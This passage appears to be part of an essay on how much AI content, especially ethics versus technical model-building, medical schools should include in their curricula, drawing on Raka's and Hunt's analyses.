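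Another reply is that waiting also has drawbacks. Raka and colleagues compare AI with electronic health records, which American hospitals adopted while medical schools largely restricted students' access and didn't formalise training. The AMA later called for structured training after observing that poor preparation was affecting first-year residents. The comparison supports teaching students to use tools they will meet at work, but a school can't use it to decide how much ethics to include.

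Hunt and colleagues' own analysis gives sceptics some support. When they excluded editorials and opinion pieces, 33 of the 170 objectives had no sources left. Ethics lost the largest share of its objectives, five of 13, while theory lost five of 49. An administrator looking for something to cut might conclude that ethics has the weakest case for inclusion.

The number of surveys or pilot courses that include a topic doesn't measure its importance, and an opinion piece can make a sound ethical argument. The crowded timetable is a stronger objection to the technical objectives that few doctors will use. Eight objectives cover preparing data and developing models, and a school could make the practical work elective without leaving its other students less able to treat patients.
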